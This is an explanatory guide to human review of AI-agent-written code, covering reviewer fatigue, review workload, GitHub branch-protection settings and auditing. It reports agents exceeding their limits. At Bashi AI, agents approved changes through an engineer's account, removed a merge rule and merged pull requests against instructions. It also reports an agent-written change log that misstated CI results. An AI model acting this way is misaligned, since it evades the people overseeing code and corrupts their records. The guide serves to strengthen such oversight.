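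### The limits of attention

A developer with eight hours a week to review 100 changes has less than five minutes for each. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, and built a theory from what practitioners wrote. In the theory, a heavier load makes people read less deeply, both directly and by tiring them. The theory is a set of hypotheses, and its sources include vendors and enthusiastic early users.

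*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found some signs of less human review in public projects run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. Among the contributors with the most signs of automation, the share of pull requests that someone else had formally reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. AI-assisted pull requests overall also had less review than others, by a median of 8 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it.

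Tidy code and tidy descriptions make quick reading feel safe. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". People believe they are more careful than this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked how willing respondents would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. For a refactor, which should reorganise code without changing what it does, 52 percent were willing if a person had written it and 20 percent if an AI had. The AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the real gap is probably smaller. Respondents may also be less suspicious in practice, after reviewing many changes in a day.

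In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) complains that agents' descriptions list everything that changed, so it takes a long time to find out what a pull request is about. Bakker wants the submitter to write the description by hand, with a sentence on what changed and why, plus any questions for the team. If there are no questions, Bakker would let the team merge the change without further review, provided it has enough trust and good enough checks. The advice on descriptions is good for any project, but skipping further review because there are no questions depends on the submitter knowing where the risk is, and the developer who made the library's first fix would have had no questions about it.

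Reviewers can also approve out of habit. The evidence people often cite is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Each prompt covers a single action, such as running a command, so the figure doesn't measure how often users accept whole changes. By August 2026 the acceptance rate had risen to 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve most of them if most actions were harmless.

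Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. They refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

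The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify making the classifier the default. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

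These findings don't measure how well people review code. In the same product, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval and 3 percent of single actions. Pull requests are more like plans than single actions, because they arrive less often and give the reader more to think about. The decline with repetition is the finding most likely to apply to code review.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a decline in code review. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent of the later half. Many of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Over the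 same months, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects went down.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. The human-written changes show only that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. Both trends can be real, since a project can review more of its changes while each reviewer approves more readily.

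One remedy Yu and colleagues suggest is to rotate reviewers, so that nobody reads an agent's work all day. But rotation sends changes to people who know that part of the code less well, and Farrag cites research that strongly links a lack of expertise among a module's reviewers to faults after release. The library could rotate among the people who know the email code and ask each reviewer to write one sentence on what the tests leave out, which is hard to do without opening the tests.

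### Who pays for the reading

When people typed their own changes, the work of writing them limited how many a project received. Agents remove most of that limit, but each change still takes as much work to review as before. One respondent to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". If twenty people each send a change like that, they save a little over three hours in total, but the maintainer spends twenty hours reading. More than three quarters of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and a quarter called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem.

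Some respondents wanted a limit on how many AI-authored pull requests one contributor can have open. The contributor then has to see one change through before sending the next, which takes some of the effort back from the maintainer. There are several objections:

- A limit of three does nothing about a hundred strangers who send one change each. In a study that predates coding agents, casual contributors made up almost half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects, although they wrote under 2 percent of the commits.
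- Contributors can get around the limit by putting several fixes into one large pull request, which is harder to read. The project would need a limit on size as well.
- If the maintainers are slow, the limit holds up reliable contributors through no fault of their own. The project can exempt people with a good record, but newcomers then wait longest.
- If the limit covers only AI-authored changes, contributors have another reason not to disclose AI use.

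A project can instead ask people to discuss a change before submitting it, so that it can decide whether it wants the change before anyone has to read code. This is too much trouble for a spelling correction, though, and agents can write proposals as easily as they write code. If respondents suspected a newcomer of submitting low-effort AI work, 38 percent would ask for prior discussion, and more than half would ask the newcomer to show that they understand the change.

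Each of these rules also turns away some people who might have become good contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey in which about 30 percent of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience discouraged them. It also cites a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without AI-generated contributions. A maintainer can add two sentences to a refusal to explain what would reopen the change, as the library did, so that the newcomer can try again.

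Maintainers might prefer software that flags changes that will take a lot of effort to review as they arrive. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained models on what is visible when a pull request opens. The models were good at predicting whether a project would merge it, but only modestly good at predicting how many comments it would attract or how long merging would take. The length and form of the description were among the most useful signals for predicting acceptance. An agent can write a description of any length and form on request, so a project that sorted its queue this way would soon favour contributors who write good prompts.

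A company has a simpler remedy because the submitter and the reader work for the same employer. It can require submitters to answer the first four reading questions themselves before they ask a colleague to review the change. Bakker also holds submitters responsible, and argues that code review shouldn't exist to check whether someone did their job.

### When nobody has read the code

Code review used to mean that at least two people knew a piece of code, its author and its reviewer. If an agent writes a change and the team merges it unread, there may be nobody who knows it. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between what the code does and what the team understands. In their theory, this debt leads to more debt, because people who don't know the code can't properly review the next change to it, and so learn even less. Reading only for a change's purpose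 and design, and leaving the individual lines to automated review, adds to the debt even when done attentively.

The way people talk in reviews has changed too. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 percent of human comments on human-written code asked for an explanation or a reason, compared with 17 percent on agent-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 54 of the 195 people who gave usable answers about communication described a shift from mentoring towards shorter, more direct exchanges. One said of AI reviews, "I can be totally blunt." Bluntness makes sense if the only reader is a program, but colleagues have also learned from explanations addressed to someone else.

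An agent can explain on request what any part of the code does, which is one argument that a team no longer needs to carry this knowledge. But the agent is less good at explaining why the code does it, unless somebody wrote the reason down. It could tell the library's developers that the reminder goes out on the due date, but not whether the library chose that day or inherited it by accident. Someone also has to notice when the agent's explanation is wrong. How much losing this knowledge harms teams is still uncertain, because most of the evidence is testimony, and the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed were split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code.

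Staff can keep the knowledge the library needs most without reading everything. They could make sure that two people can explain the current code for fines, borrowers' emails and logins without asking an agent. After each change in those areas, the author could spend five minutes explaining it to the second person, including what else uses the code. If neither of them knows which emails depend on the due date, they should read the due-date code together before the next change to it.

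## Keeping a passing check from merging a change by itself

Careful review protects a project only if a change can't merge until the review is finished. Administrators control this through settings on the site that hosts the code, and some common combinations of settings let a change merge as soon as its checks pass.

### How GitHub decides that a change may merge

On GitHub, administrators protect a branch, usually the main one, by setting conditions that a pull request must meet before it can be merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes about a dozen. Besides required checks, they include approval by a set number of reviewers with write access (permission to change the repository) and by code owners, the people listed as responsible for the changed files. Once a pull request meets every condition, someone can merge it manually, or GitHub merges it automatically if a developer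 has turned on automatic merging in advance.

Automatic merging does no harm if a person must also approve the change, because the change still waits for that person. But if the library required only passing tests, the team would in effect accept any change that passed them. If an agent wrote the first overdue fix, it could open the pull request at 10:00 and switch on automatic merging. When the tests finished at 10:04, the change would merge without anyone having considered whether it should.

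GitHub lets a change merge even if a required check ends as "skipped" or "neutral" rather than passing. Any person or program with write access can set a check's result, unless the administrators name the app that must report it. Administrators are exempt from all these conditions by default.

### A configuration, in order

The agent's account comes first, because the later settings work only if GitHub can tell the agent from a person.

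1. Give the agent its own account, without administrator rights. An account that can open pull requests can also review them, as Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?*, so a team can't take away only the power to approve. But approvals from accounts without write access don't count, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. The agent can therefore work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, with only read access to the original.
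2. Protect the main branch, and require a pull request with at least one approval.
3. Require approval from code owners, give every file an owner, and list only people. Anthropic recommends this in its course for Claude users because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards a plain total. If an agent does need write access, this rule stops its approvals from being enough.
4. Assign senior owners to the workflow files, which define the checks, and to the agents' instruction files. Otherwise an agent could switch off a test in the same change that breaks it.
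5. Cancel approvals when new commits alter the diff. Also require someone other than the last person to push (upload commits) to approve the latest push. A reviewer who corrects the agent's code then can't be the only person to approve the correction.
6. Require the checks, and select the CI app as their only valid source. Give each job a unique name, because duplicate names can make the results ambiguous.
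7. Add a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest code.
8. Turn on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", which ends the administrators' exemption.

A merge queue catches changes that pass separately but fail together. Suppose one change at the library renames the function `due_date`, and another adds an email job that calls it by its old name. Each passes on its own branch, but the email job would crash if both merged. The queue tests each change on top of the latest main version and any changes ahead of it, so the second one fails before it merges. The queue only reruns existing checks, so it would have passed the library's first fix again.

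The library's list of owners, in a file named CODEOWNERS, could look like this:

```
*             @library/developers
/emails/      @library/senior-developers
/fines/       @library/senior-developers
/AGENTS.md    @library/senior-developers
/.github/     @library/senior-developers
```

The last matching line in `CODEOWNERS` decides who owns a file. `CODEOWNERS` is itself in `.github/`, so it has senior owners too. GitHub uses the version on the branch the change will merge into, so an agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request.

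One owner's approval satisfies this rule, but the library wants two people besides the author to approve changes to emails and fines. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a newer type of rule that can require a set number of approvals from a named team for particular files. The team then needs at least three people, and a change to the emails may have to wait when one of them is on holiday.

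Cancelling approvals also takes up reviewers' time. At Bashi AI, the startup Manji studied, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on about a quarter of pull requests in under three weeks. In 29 cases the only cause was a commit that brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", which may teach people to approve without looking. A merge queue avoids many of these repeat approvals because authors no longer have to update their branches before merging.

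A malicious or mistaken change to a workflow that has access to passwords or other secrets could leak them before the merge, as soon as CI runs it. By default, GitHub runs no workflows on changes from its own agent until a person presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises that person to look especially closely at edits to workflow files. Administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). The agent can then see test results and correct its code without waiting for a person. A team that turns off the requirement should keep secrets out of any workflow that runs on unmerged code.

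Reviewer agents can have a similar weakness. GitHub notes that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so a change can alter the instructions of its own reviewer. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* avoids this for its approval policy by reading that policy from the default branch.

The team should then test the settings with a harmless change from the agent's account. The merge button should stay blocked after the checks pass and after the agent approves, even for an administrator.

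GitLab has similar settings, but any user can approve a change if the project has no default approval rule, according to its *Merge request approval rules*. A team using GitLab should therefore start by naming its approvers.

Older standards may need an update. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires one approval and forbids bypassing pull requests, but makes code-owner review optional. That was reasonable when people gave nearly all approvals. In March 2026, Anthropic described approval as "a human call" that its review product would not make. Eight months later, it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that includes Claude Approvals, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. Now that approvals from Copilot and Claude can count, a repository that follows the agency's compulsory branch rules could merge a change that only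 an agent has approved.

### How many people have reviewed it?

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks an agent to fix the overdue email, reads the result and approves it. The pull-request page shows two accounts, but only one person has looked at the change.

The person who asked the agent for a change is arguably an independent reviewer, because she didn't write the code and can compare it with her request. But she will probably approve code that faithfully carries out a mistaken request. For example, if she wrongly believes that a library book is overdue on its due date, she will ask for the wrong comparison and be satisfied when she sees it. A colleague might not share that belief and could catch the error.

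The rules in use give her approval different weight:

| Rule | What Ruiz's approval does | Can the change merge if nobody else looks? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, when Copilot opened the pull request | Doesn't count | No, if the project requires an approval |
| GitHub, when another agent's account opened it | Counts as one approval | Yes, if the project requires one |
| Claude Approvals, with one person required | Meets the requirement | Yes |
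| The Claude Code team's process | Makes her the one person involved | Yes, unless its risk tier requires two people |
| SLSA Source Level 4 | Counts as one of two people | No |
| The library's tiers | Doesn't count, because she is the author | Only in the lowest tier |

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that GitHub's Copilot rule exists to ensure an independent review before the merge. GitHub can apply the rule because it knows who gave Copilot the task, which it usually can't know for another company's agent.

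The library can get the same result with any agent if the person who directs it also opens the pull request. The agent pushes its commits from its own account, and Ruiz opens the pull request from hers. She is then the author on GitHub, which doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. If the agent uses a fork, Ruiz needs access to the fork too. This arrangement doesn't work for an agent that runs on a schedule and opens its own pull requests. For those pull requests, the library should require one more approval than usual, in case one of the approvers is the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

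SLSA, a standard for showing how software was produced, has the strictest rule in the table. At its highest source level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, including any edits made during review. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Two people satisfy the rule if one submits the change and the other reviews it, or if both review it. An agent isn't a person, so two people must review any change it submits from its own account.

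The rule is meant to stop anyone from changing the software alone. An early version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* describes an attacker who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Someone who directs an agent and then approves its work can also change the software alone, even if they mean no harm. The requirement is hard for small projects to meet, and impossible for one with a single maintainer. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) called two-party review "a controversial topic" within its own community.

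The Claude Code team doesn't count an agent's approval as a person's either, but it wants most changes to involve at most one person, as paddo and Wang report. That approach suits a team that worries mainly about mistakes and can undo them quickly. It gives less protection against a dishonest employee, who could direct an agent to write something harmful and be the only person to see it.

### When an agent uses a person's account

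None of these rules works if the agent can log in as the person whose approval they require. Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, found that this had happened in the company's repository. All 263 changes that people or agents merged into the main branch over two weeks in October 2026 had passed the required check and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from Manji's account. Agents had also written at least 57 of those 71 changes.

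Manji had made the decision behind some of the 71 approvals and had an agent pass it on, but left other decisions to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases. Manji had no session logs from the other two engineers' computers, so the number of agent-submitted approvals could be higher. This is one three-person company, but any team whose agents use its developers' logins could have the same problem.

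An agent can act through a developer's GitHub account by accident. GitHub's command-line tool keeps the developer logged in, and an agent running under the same user account on that computer can usually use the login too. The agent should run in a separate environment that contains only its own credentials. Manji considered adding a session number to each approval, but an agent could write the number itself. An approval is better evidence of a person's decision if it comes from an account that no agent can use. Manji proposed separate accounts and human code owners but had not yet tried them when the study ended.

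### Emergencies

Sometimes a team can't wait for a second person to review a change. Even then, the safest emergency measure may not need a merge. If the library discovers at six in the evening that that night's job will charge every borrower a fine, someone can stop the job and leave the fix until the morning.

If a change must merge at once, a named person should bypass the rules for that change only. Turning the rules off removes their protection from everything that merges in the meantime. At Bashi AI, an agent session removed the rule that bound administrators one afternoon in September. The rule was off for about two hours, and nine pull requests merged without approval. During a security repair later that month, scripts lifted the rules before individual merges and restored them right after. In all, 17 merges into the main and production branches lacked prior approval in that period.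 Thirteen were approved later, and four were never approved.

A bypass of the merge rules needs a deadline for review. The library could let either of two senior developers bypass the rules to stop harm to borrowers, if they explain why in an issue. A colleague then reviews the change by the end of the next working day. If nobody does, the team reverts it, unless reverting would bring the emergency back. Agents should never be able to bypass the rules, because an agent told to finish a task may treat any obstacle as an emergency.

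A bypass also affects what the team can claim to others. Under SLSA, a rule counts only while the project applies it continuously, so one merge with the rule switched off ends the record. The project can start a new record with the next revision, but it can't claim that the rule protected the emergency change.

### Automatic merging for one kind of change

A team may also decide that certain changes can merge without anyone reading them. The library's lowest tier includes typing errors in the developers' notes. Someone should write down that decision, so that it doesn't survive only as an unexplained setting:

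```
Change:      Spelling corrections in docs/notes/
Source:      The library's agent account
Conditions:  Required checks pass, Copilot approves, no other files change
Reason:      Borrowers don't use these files, and a revert restores them
Record:      People read 34 of these changes, and the team reverted none
Decided by:  Ana Ruiz and Tom Osei, 1 December 2026
Owner:       Tom Osei
Ends:        1 June 2027, or the first time the team reverts one
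```

The owner is responsible for changes that nobody read, and can end the exception if the agent or its instructions change. To set up the exception, the library lists `/docs/notes/` in CODEOWNERS without an owner, and allows Copilot to approve files only in that folder. Any other reviewer with write access could then approve them too. The team accepts this because the files are harmless, and it should keep agent instructions out of the folder.

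Claude Approvals can do something similar with a rule that requires no human approval for certain files. However, a rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't by itself start a review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has examined. The rules also can't depend on CI results, so the tests have to remain a separate required check.

SLSA allows permanent exceptions for "trusted robots" such as Dependabot, a bot that updates the libraries a project uses. It defines these as authorised automation that works in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent may technically meet that definition because a user can't rewrite the agent's own code, but one person's prompt can make it write almost anything. A narrow exception is easier to defend than one for everything the agent submits.

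### Common faults

Written instructions don't replace limits on an agent's permissions. In August, Bashi AI gave an agent a research task and told it to take no action, but the agent merged two pull requests. Of 45 corrections the company later wrote for its agents, 35 were written instructions that no setting or program enforced.

| Fault | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a person's login | The person can't remember giving an approval | Separate accounts and credentials |
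| The agent can change the merge rules | The required number of approvals drops to zero and returns seconds later | Take away its administrator rights |
| The agent can edit its own checks | A check suddenly finishes much faster or ends as "skipped" | Human owners for workflow files |
| Administrators are exempt | Changes without approval all come from the same few accounts | Apply the rules to administrators |
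| A merge script reads a summary instead of the required check | The team's log says "passed" but the check's own page says "failed" | Read the named check on the latest commit |
| The rules protect only the main branch | Several pull requests merge into working branches within seconds | Protect those branches too, or review the combined change before it reaches main |
| The approval policy is only advisory | A merged change still has a policy check waiting for a person | Make the policy check a required one |

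Several of these come from Bashi AI. One of its agents merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, and for six of them the required check on the final version had not started. The combined change still got a new approval and passed a check before it reached the main branch, so that branch's rules worked as the company intended.

A conditional approval can also let a change merge too early. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two agent-written changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should choose "Request changes", which blocks the merge on a branch with required reviews, and approve only after the condition is met.

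## Auditing the workflow

Settings can fail without anyone noticing, as several did at Bashi AI, so a team needs to audit its workflow regularly. The audit should check whether people and agents followed the rules, whether reviewers found faults, and whether the merged changes kept working.

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The library's first overdue fix followed all the team's rules, but the review missed the fault and the team had to revert the change. A developer who merges a correct change without approval breaks the rules but causes no harm.

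### Records for each change

An audit can use only what the team has kept. The table shows the records for Ana Ruiz's fix.

| Record | Ruiz's fix | How a team can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | An agent wrote the code and tests | A squash or a setting removes the trailer |
| Responsible person | Ana Ruiz | The history names only the agent's account |
| Agent and version | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | The label says only "LLM" |
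| Check results | Passed on the final commit | The CI service deletes old logs |
| Findings and outcomes | A failed job skips reminders; the team opened a separate issue | Someone closes the comment without giving a reason |
| Approvers | Tom Osei and Lena Park | An agent approves through a person's account |
| Risk tier | Two people, because it changes borrowers' emails | The team rewrites its rules and doesn't keep the old version |
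| Later events | No revert or incident after 60 days | A correction doesn't name the change it repairs |

Records of the label, the agent's version, the responsible person and any later events should last as long as the code is in use, because a fault can surface years after the merge. Trailers in the merged commit preserve the first three with no extra work. For later events, the library can use the kernel's "Fixes:" line, which names the commit that a correction repairs. Records of check results, findings, approvals and tiers should last at least until the end of the next outside audit, which may cover a whole year.

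Session logs are often deleted quickly. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could study only sessions from mid-September onward, although the repository dated from July. A team can save the logs for its strictest tier, or compare labels with logs every month before the logs expire. Prompts may contain borrowers' details, which is a reason not to keep every log indefinitely.

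Teams also need a history of the rules. GitHub's settings pages show only the current rules, and Bashi AI's plan gave no automated access to the log of past changes. Manji had to reconstruct those changes from the company's change log and commands in the transcripts. The contents of a check can change too. In October the company split its required check into several jobs but kept the name `test`, so passes in September and November were evidence of different things.

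An auditor should rely on the hosting site's records where possible, because a project's change log can be wrong. Bashi AI's change log, which agents helped to write, listed four merges as having passed CI, but three had failed the required check and the fourth merged before the check had started.

### Were the rules followed?

A program can check the simplest rules on every merge. Manji wrote one that looks for two things:

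- Someone other than the author approved the exact final commit before the merge, and that approval still stood.
- The required check on that commit started before the merge and had passed by then.

The program needed roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to audit 786 pull requests, so a team could run it every night. Excluding merges from the bot that updates libraries, 103 of 391 merges met both conditions before the company began working under its approval rule. In the first week under the rule, 41 of 59 did, and afterwards 267 of 273 did. The six that failed after that week were all in working branches that the rule didn't cover. The program doesn't depend on GitHub's enforcement, so it can find merges made while someone had switched the rules off.

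The list of merges should come from the main branch's history, because a commit pushed directly has no pull request. Manji compared the history with the pull requests and found seven direct commits, all from the repository's first two days.

Software can't easily decide whether a change was in the right tier or whether the team had a good reason to dismiss a finding. A person has to judge those, and can do so for a random sample. If *v* is the true share of merges that break a rule and *n* is the size of the sample, then:

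```
chance of finding no violations = (1 − v)^n
```

If the true violation rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 would contain no violations only 4.9 percent of the time. A team that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. That limit rises to about 1.6 percent if the team finds one violation, and to about 2.6 percent if it finds three.

That limit applies to all merges together. If only 5 percent of merges are in the strictest tier, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and finding no violations among 15 is still consistent with a violation rate as high as 18 percent. The team should sample each tier separately, and a small team can examine every change in the strictest tier.

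Random samples can also miss a short lapse. Suppose a team merged 800 changes in a quarter, nine of them without approval on an afternoon when the rules were off. A random sample of 100 would miss all nine about 30 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore check every merge from any period when someone had changed the settings.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. The 71 merges at Bashi AI whose only approval was submitted by an agent all met both of Manji's conditions. An auditor can check such approvals by asking a few approvers each week what they decided and read, while they still remember.

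### Did review find faults?

To measure how many faults the review process catches, a team can plant known faults in a copy of the repository from which nothing can reach users. Someone who won't be reviewing prepares 40 changes with one serious fault each, based on the project's past mistakes where possible, and mixes in a similar number of sound changes to measure false alarms. The reviewers agree to the exercise but don't know which changes are faulty. This tests the whole process rather than just one layer of it, as scoring a reviewer agent on past incidents does.

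Suppose the process catches 26 of the 40 faults, or 65 percent. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. The team should also record which layer caught each one:

| Layer | Faults that reached it | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Reviewer agent | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| People | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Whole process | 40 | 26 | 65% |

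People have the lowest share here, but they saw only the faults that the tests and the agent had missed. Without them, five more faults would have merged and the overall rate would have been 52.5 percent.

A test of this size can reveal a serious weakness but not a modest improvement. If 30 of 40 faults were caught in the next round, the plausible range would be 60 to 86 percent, which overlaps widely with the earlier range. The team would need about 330 faults in each round to reliably detect a rise from 65 to 75 percent. Agents can produce and review that many, but the team can't expect people to read them.

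Planted faults are also limited to mistakes that somebody has thought of. Nobody at the library would have thought to plant the fault behind the late reminders before it happened. The team should therefore reread a random sample of merged changes, preferably with a different model, since the second reviews in paddo's logs often found serious bugs that Claude had missed.

If two reviewers reread the same sample separately, the overlap between the faults they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so it may have found half of all the faults, which would put the total at 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 would remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of fault, as two copies of one model might.

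### Are the labels complete?

Session logs are the best evidence of whether agent-written changes carry labels. At Bashi AI, Manji associated 657 merged pull requests with agents, but only 229 (35 percent) had an explicit mark. The other 428 came from Manji's account without one. Transcripts were available for 342 of those and showed that an agent session had opened 330. There were no transcripts from the other engineers' computers. If agents also wrote the other engineers' 66 unmarked pull requests, only 32 percent of agent-written pull requests had a mark.

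Where logs are missing, the team can ask developers confidentially about particular changes. To protect their answers, each developer privately tosses a coin for each change, answers "yes, an agent wrote most of it" on heads, and tells the truth on tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that an agent wrote the change. If agents wrote a share *p* of the changes, the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + *p*/2. With 140 "yes" answers out of 200, *p* is about 40 percent. If 30 percent of the same changes are correctly labelled as agent-written, about three quarters of the agent-written changes have labels. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the true value of *p* could be anything from about 27 to 53 percent. The method suits a company with hundreds of changes to ask about, but at the library it would be simpler to talk to people.

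Software that guesses authorship from the code or its description can't replace either method. The detectors that Horikawa and colleagues trained produced both false positives and false negatives. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a detector that reads the text of pull requests instead. In a manual review of the 40 supposedly human pull requests with the highest scores, 14 openly disclosed AI use, 16 had the tidy headings and checklists typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. The detector had found some mislabelled changes, but an auditor could not have proved whether AI was used in the other 26.

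Detectors also go out of date. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), a study of student projects, used a detector tuned to ChatGPT's writing in 2023. By 2025, developers had trained models to avoid the phrases it looked for, so a lack of matches was not evidence that students were using less AI.

Label counts also vary greatly between tools. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool. The odds that a commit explicitly credited the tool were 27 times as high for Claude as for Copilot. For example, if 10 percent of the Copilot commits had credited the tool, about 75 percent of the Claude commits would have. Searching for tool names would be even less reliable than counting labels, because two thirds of the commits mentioned a tool without crediting it, as in "add Copilot support".

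Requests for disclosure and individual habits also affect how many changes are labelled. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found disclosures on 0.43 percent of pull requests from 2026 in the median quantum-computing project and on 4.56 percent in the median project from a group of other scientific software. All eight projects in the second group asked contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects did. In one project, one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure. A team should therefore calculate completeness for each contributor as well as overall. It should also expect labels to increase after it introduces a policy, even if nobody uses agents more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that linked explicit AI policies with more disclosure.

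### Did merged changes hold up?

For each tier, the team should count reverts, incidents and corrections within a fixed period after the merge, such as 60 days. Somebody then has to read each one, because the totals mix serious and trivial events. Adams and colleagues note that developers can fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes land close together.

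Many popular measures of review describe activity, and a team can improve them without making its software any safer. Each needs a measure of harm beside it:

| Measure | How it misleads | Measure of harm to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Agents can submit them, and exported data may include cancelled ones | Serious faults that users met in approved changes |
| Comments | Instructions to agents and "looks good to me" count as much as a serious bug | Serious planted faults that review missed |
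| Review time | Waiting looks like reading, and skimming looks like efficiency | Hours spent repairing merged changes |
| Overall revert rate | It falls when the team merges more easy changes | Incidents and their damage within each tier |

At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours once the approval rule began to apply. The company was also working through a backlog, merging changes one at a time and altering its CI, so the increase is not clear evidence of more careful review. Manji treats the figure only as context. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 2.7 to 5.2 percent. This shows that some reviewers objected, but it doesn't measure how closely they read the code.

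According to Wang, the Claude Code team records the median and 95th percentile of the number of human approvals per pull request. The 95th percentile is useful because a few changes may take a lot of people's time even when the typical change takes none.

Managers should be careful about rewarding any of these numbers. If a team is praised for having few reverts, its developers have a reason to fix a fault with a new change even when reverting would be quicker and safer. Counting these fixes along with the reverts removes that incentive.

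### What outside auditors ask

Companies that handle other people's data or money may also have to satisfy an outside auditor. Their clients often ask for SOC 2, an audit of how a service company protects the data in its care. The auditors use the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Under CC8.1, the criterion for change control, organisations are expected to authorise, document, test and approve their changes, among other steps. According to Manji, CC8.1 doesn't prescribe review by two people. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence.

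*Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a summary of the 2022 revised guidance by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, says that no one should be able to approve or test their own work. An agent that writes a change and runs its own tests would not meet this requirement, so a team should be able to point to a CI run that the agent could not alter.

Of the 71 changes with only an agent-submitted approval, 43 reached production. Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production and to read the agent-submitted approvals as the technical lead's own. Manji plans to disclose these approvals in the company's description of its system. No auditor had assessed the evidence when the study appeared, so it is unknown how one would judge it.

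If the library takes card payments for fines, card industry rules may apply. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) tells assessors to pick recent changes and trace each one back to its change-control documents. It also requires organisations to separate roles so that they deploy only reviewed and approved changes, partly because two people would then have to collude to hide something. A small organisation can meet that goal with other procedures that show who is accountable.

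The standard's code review rules were not written for agents. WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released* reproduces the general rule, which requires review for security weaknesses before release and allows automated review. When people do the review, requirement 6.2.3.1, also on WithPCI's site, adds that the reviewer must be someone other than "the originating code author" and that management must approve the change. If the agent counts as the author, Ruiz could direct it and then review its code herself. That would satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose of separating roles, so a cautious team should treat Ruiz as the author, as the library's tiers do.

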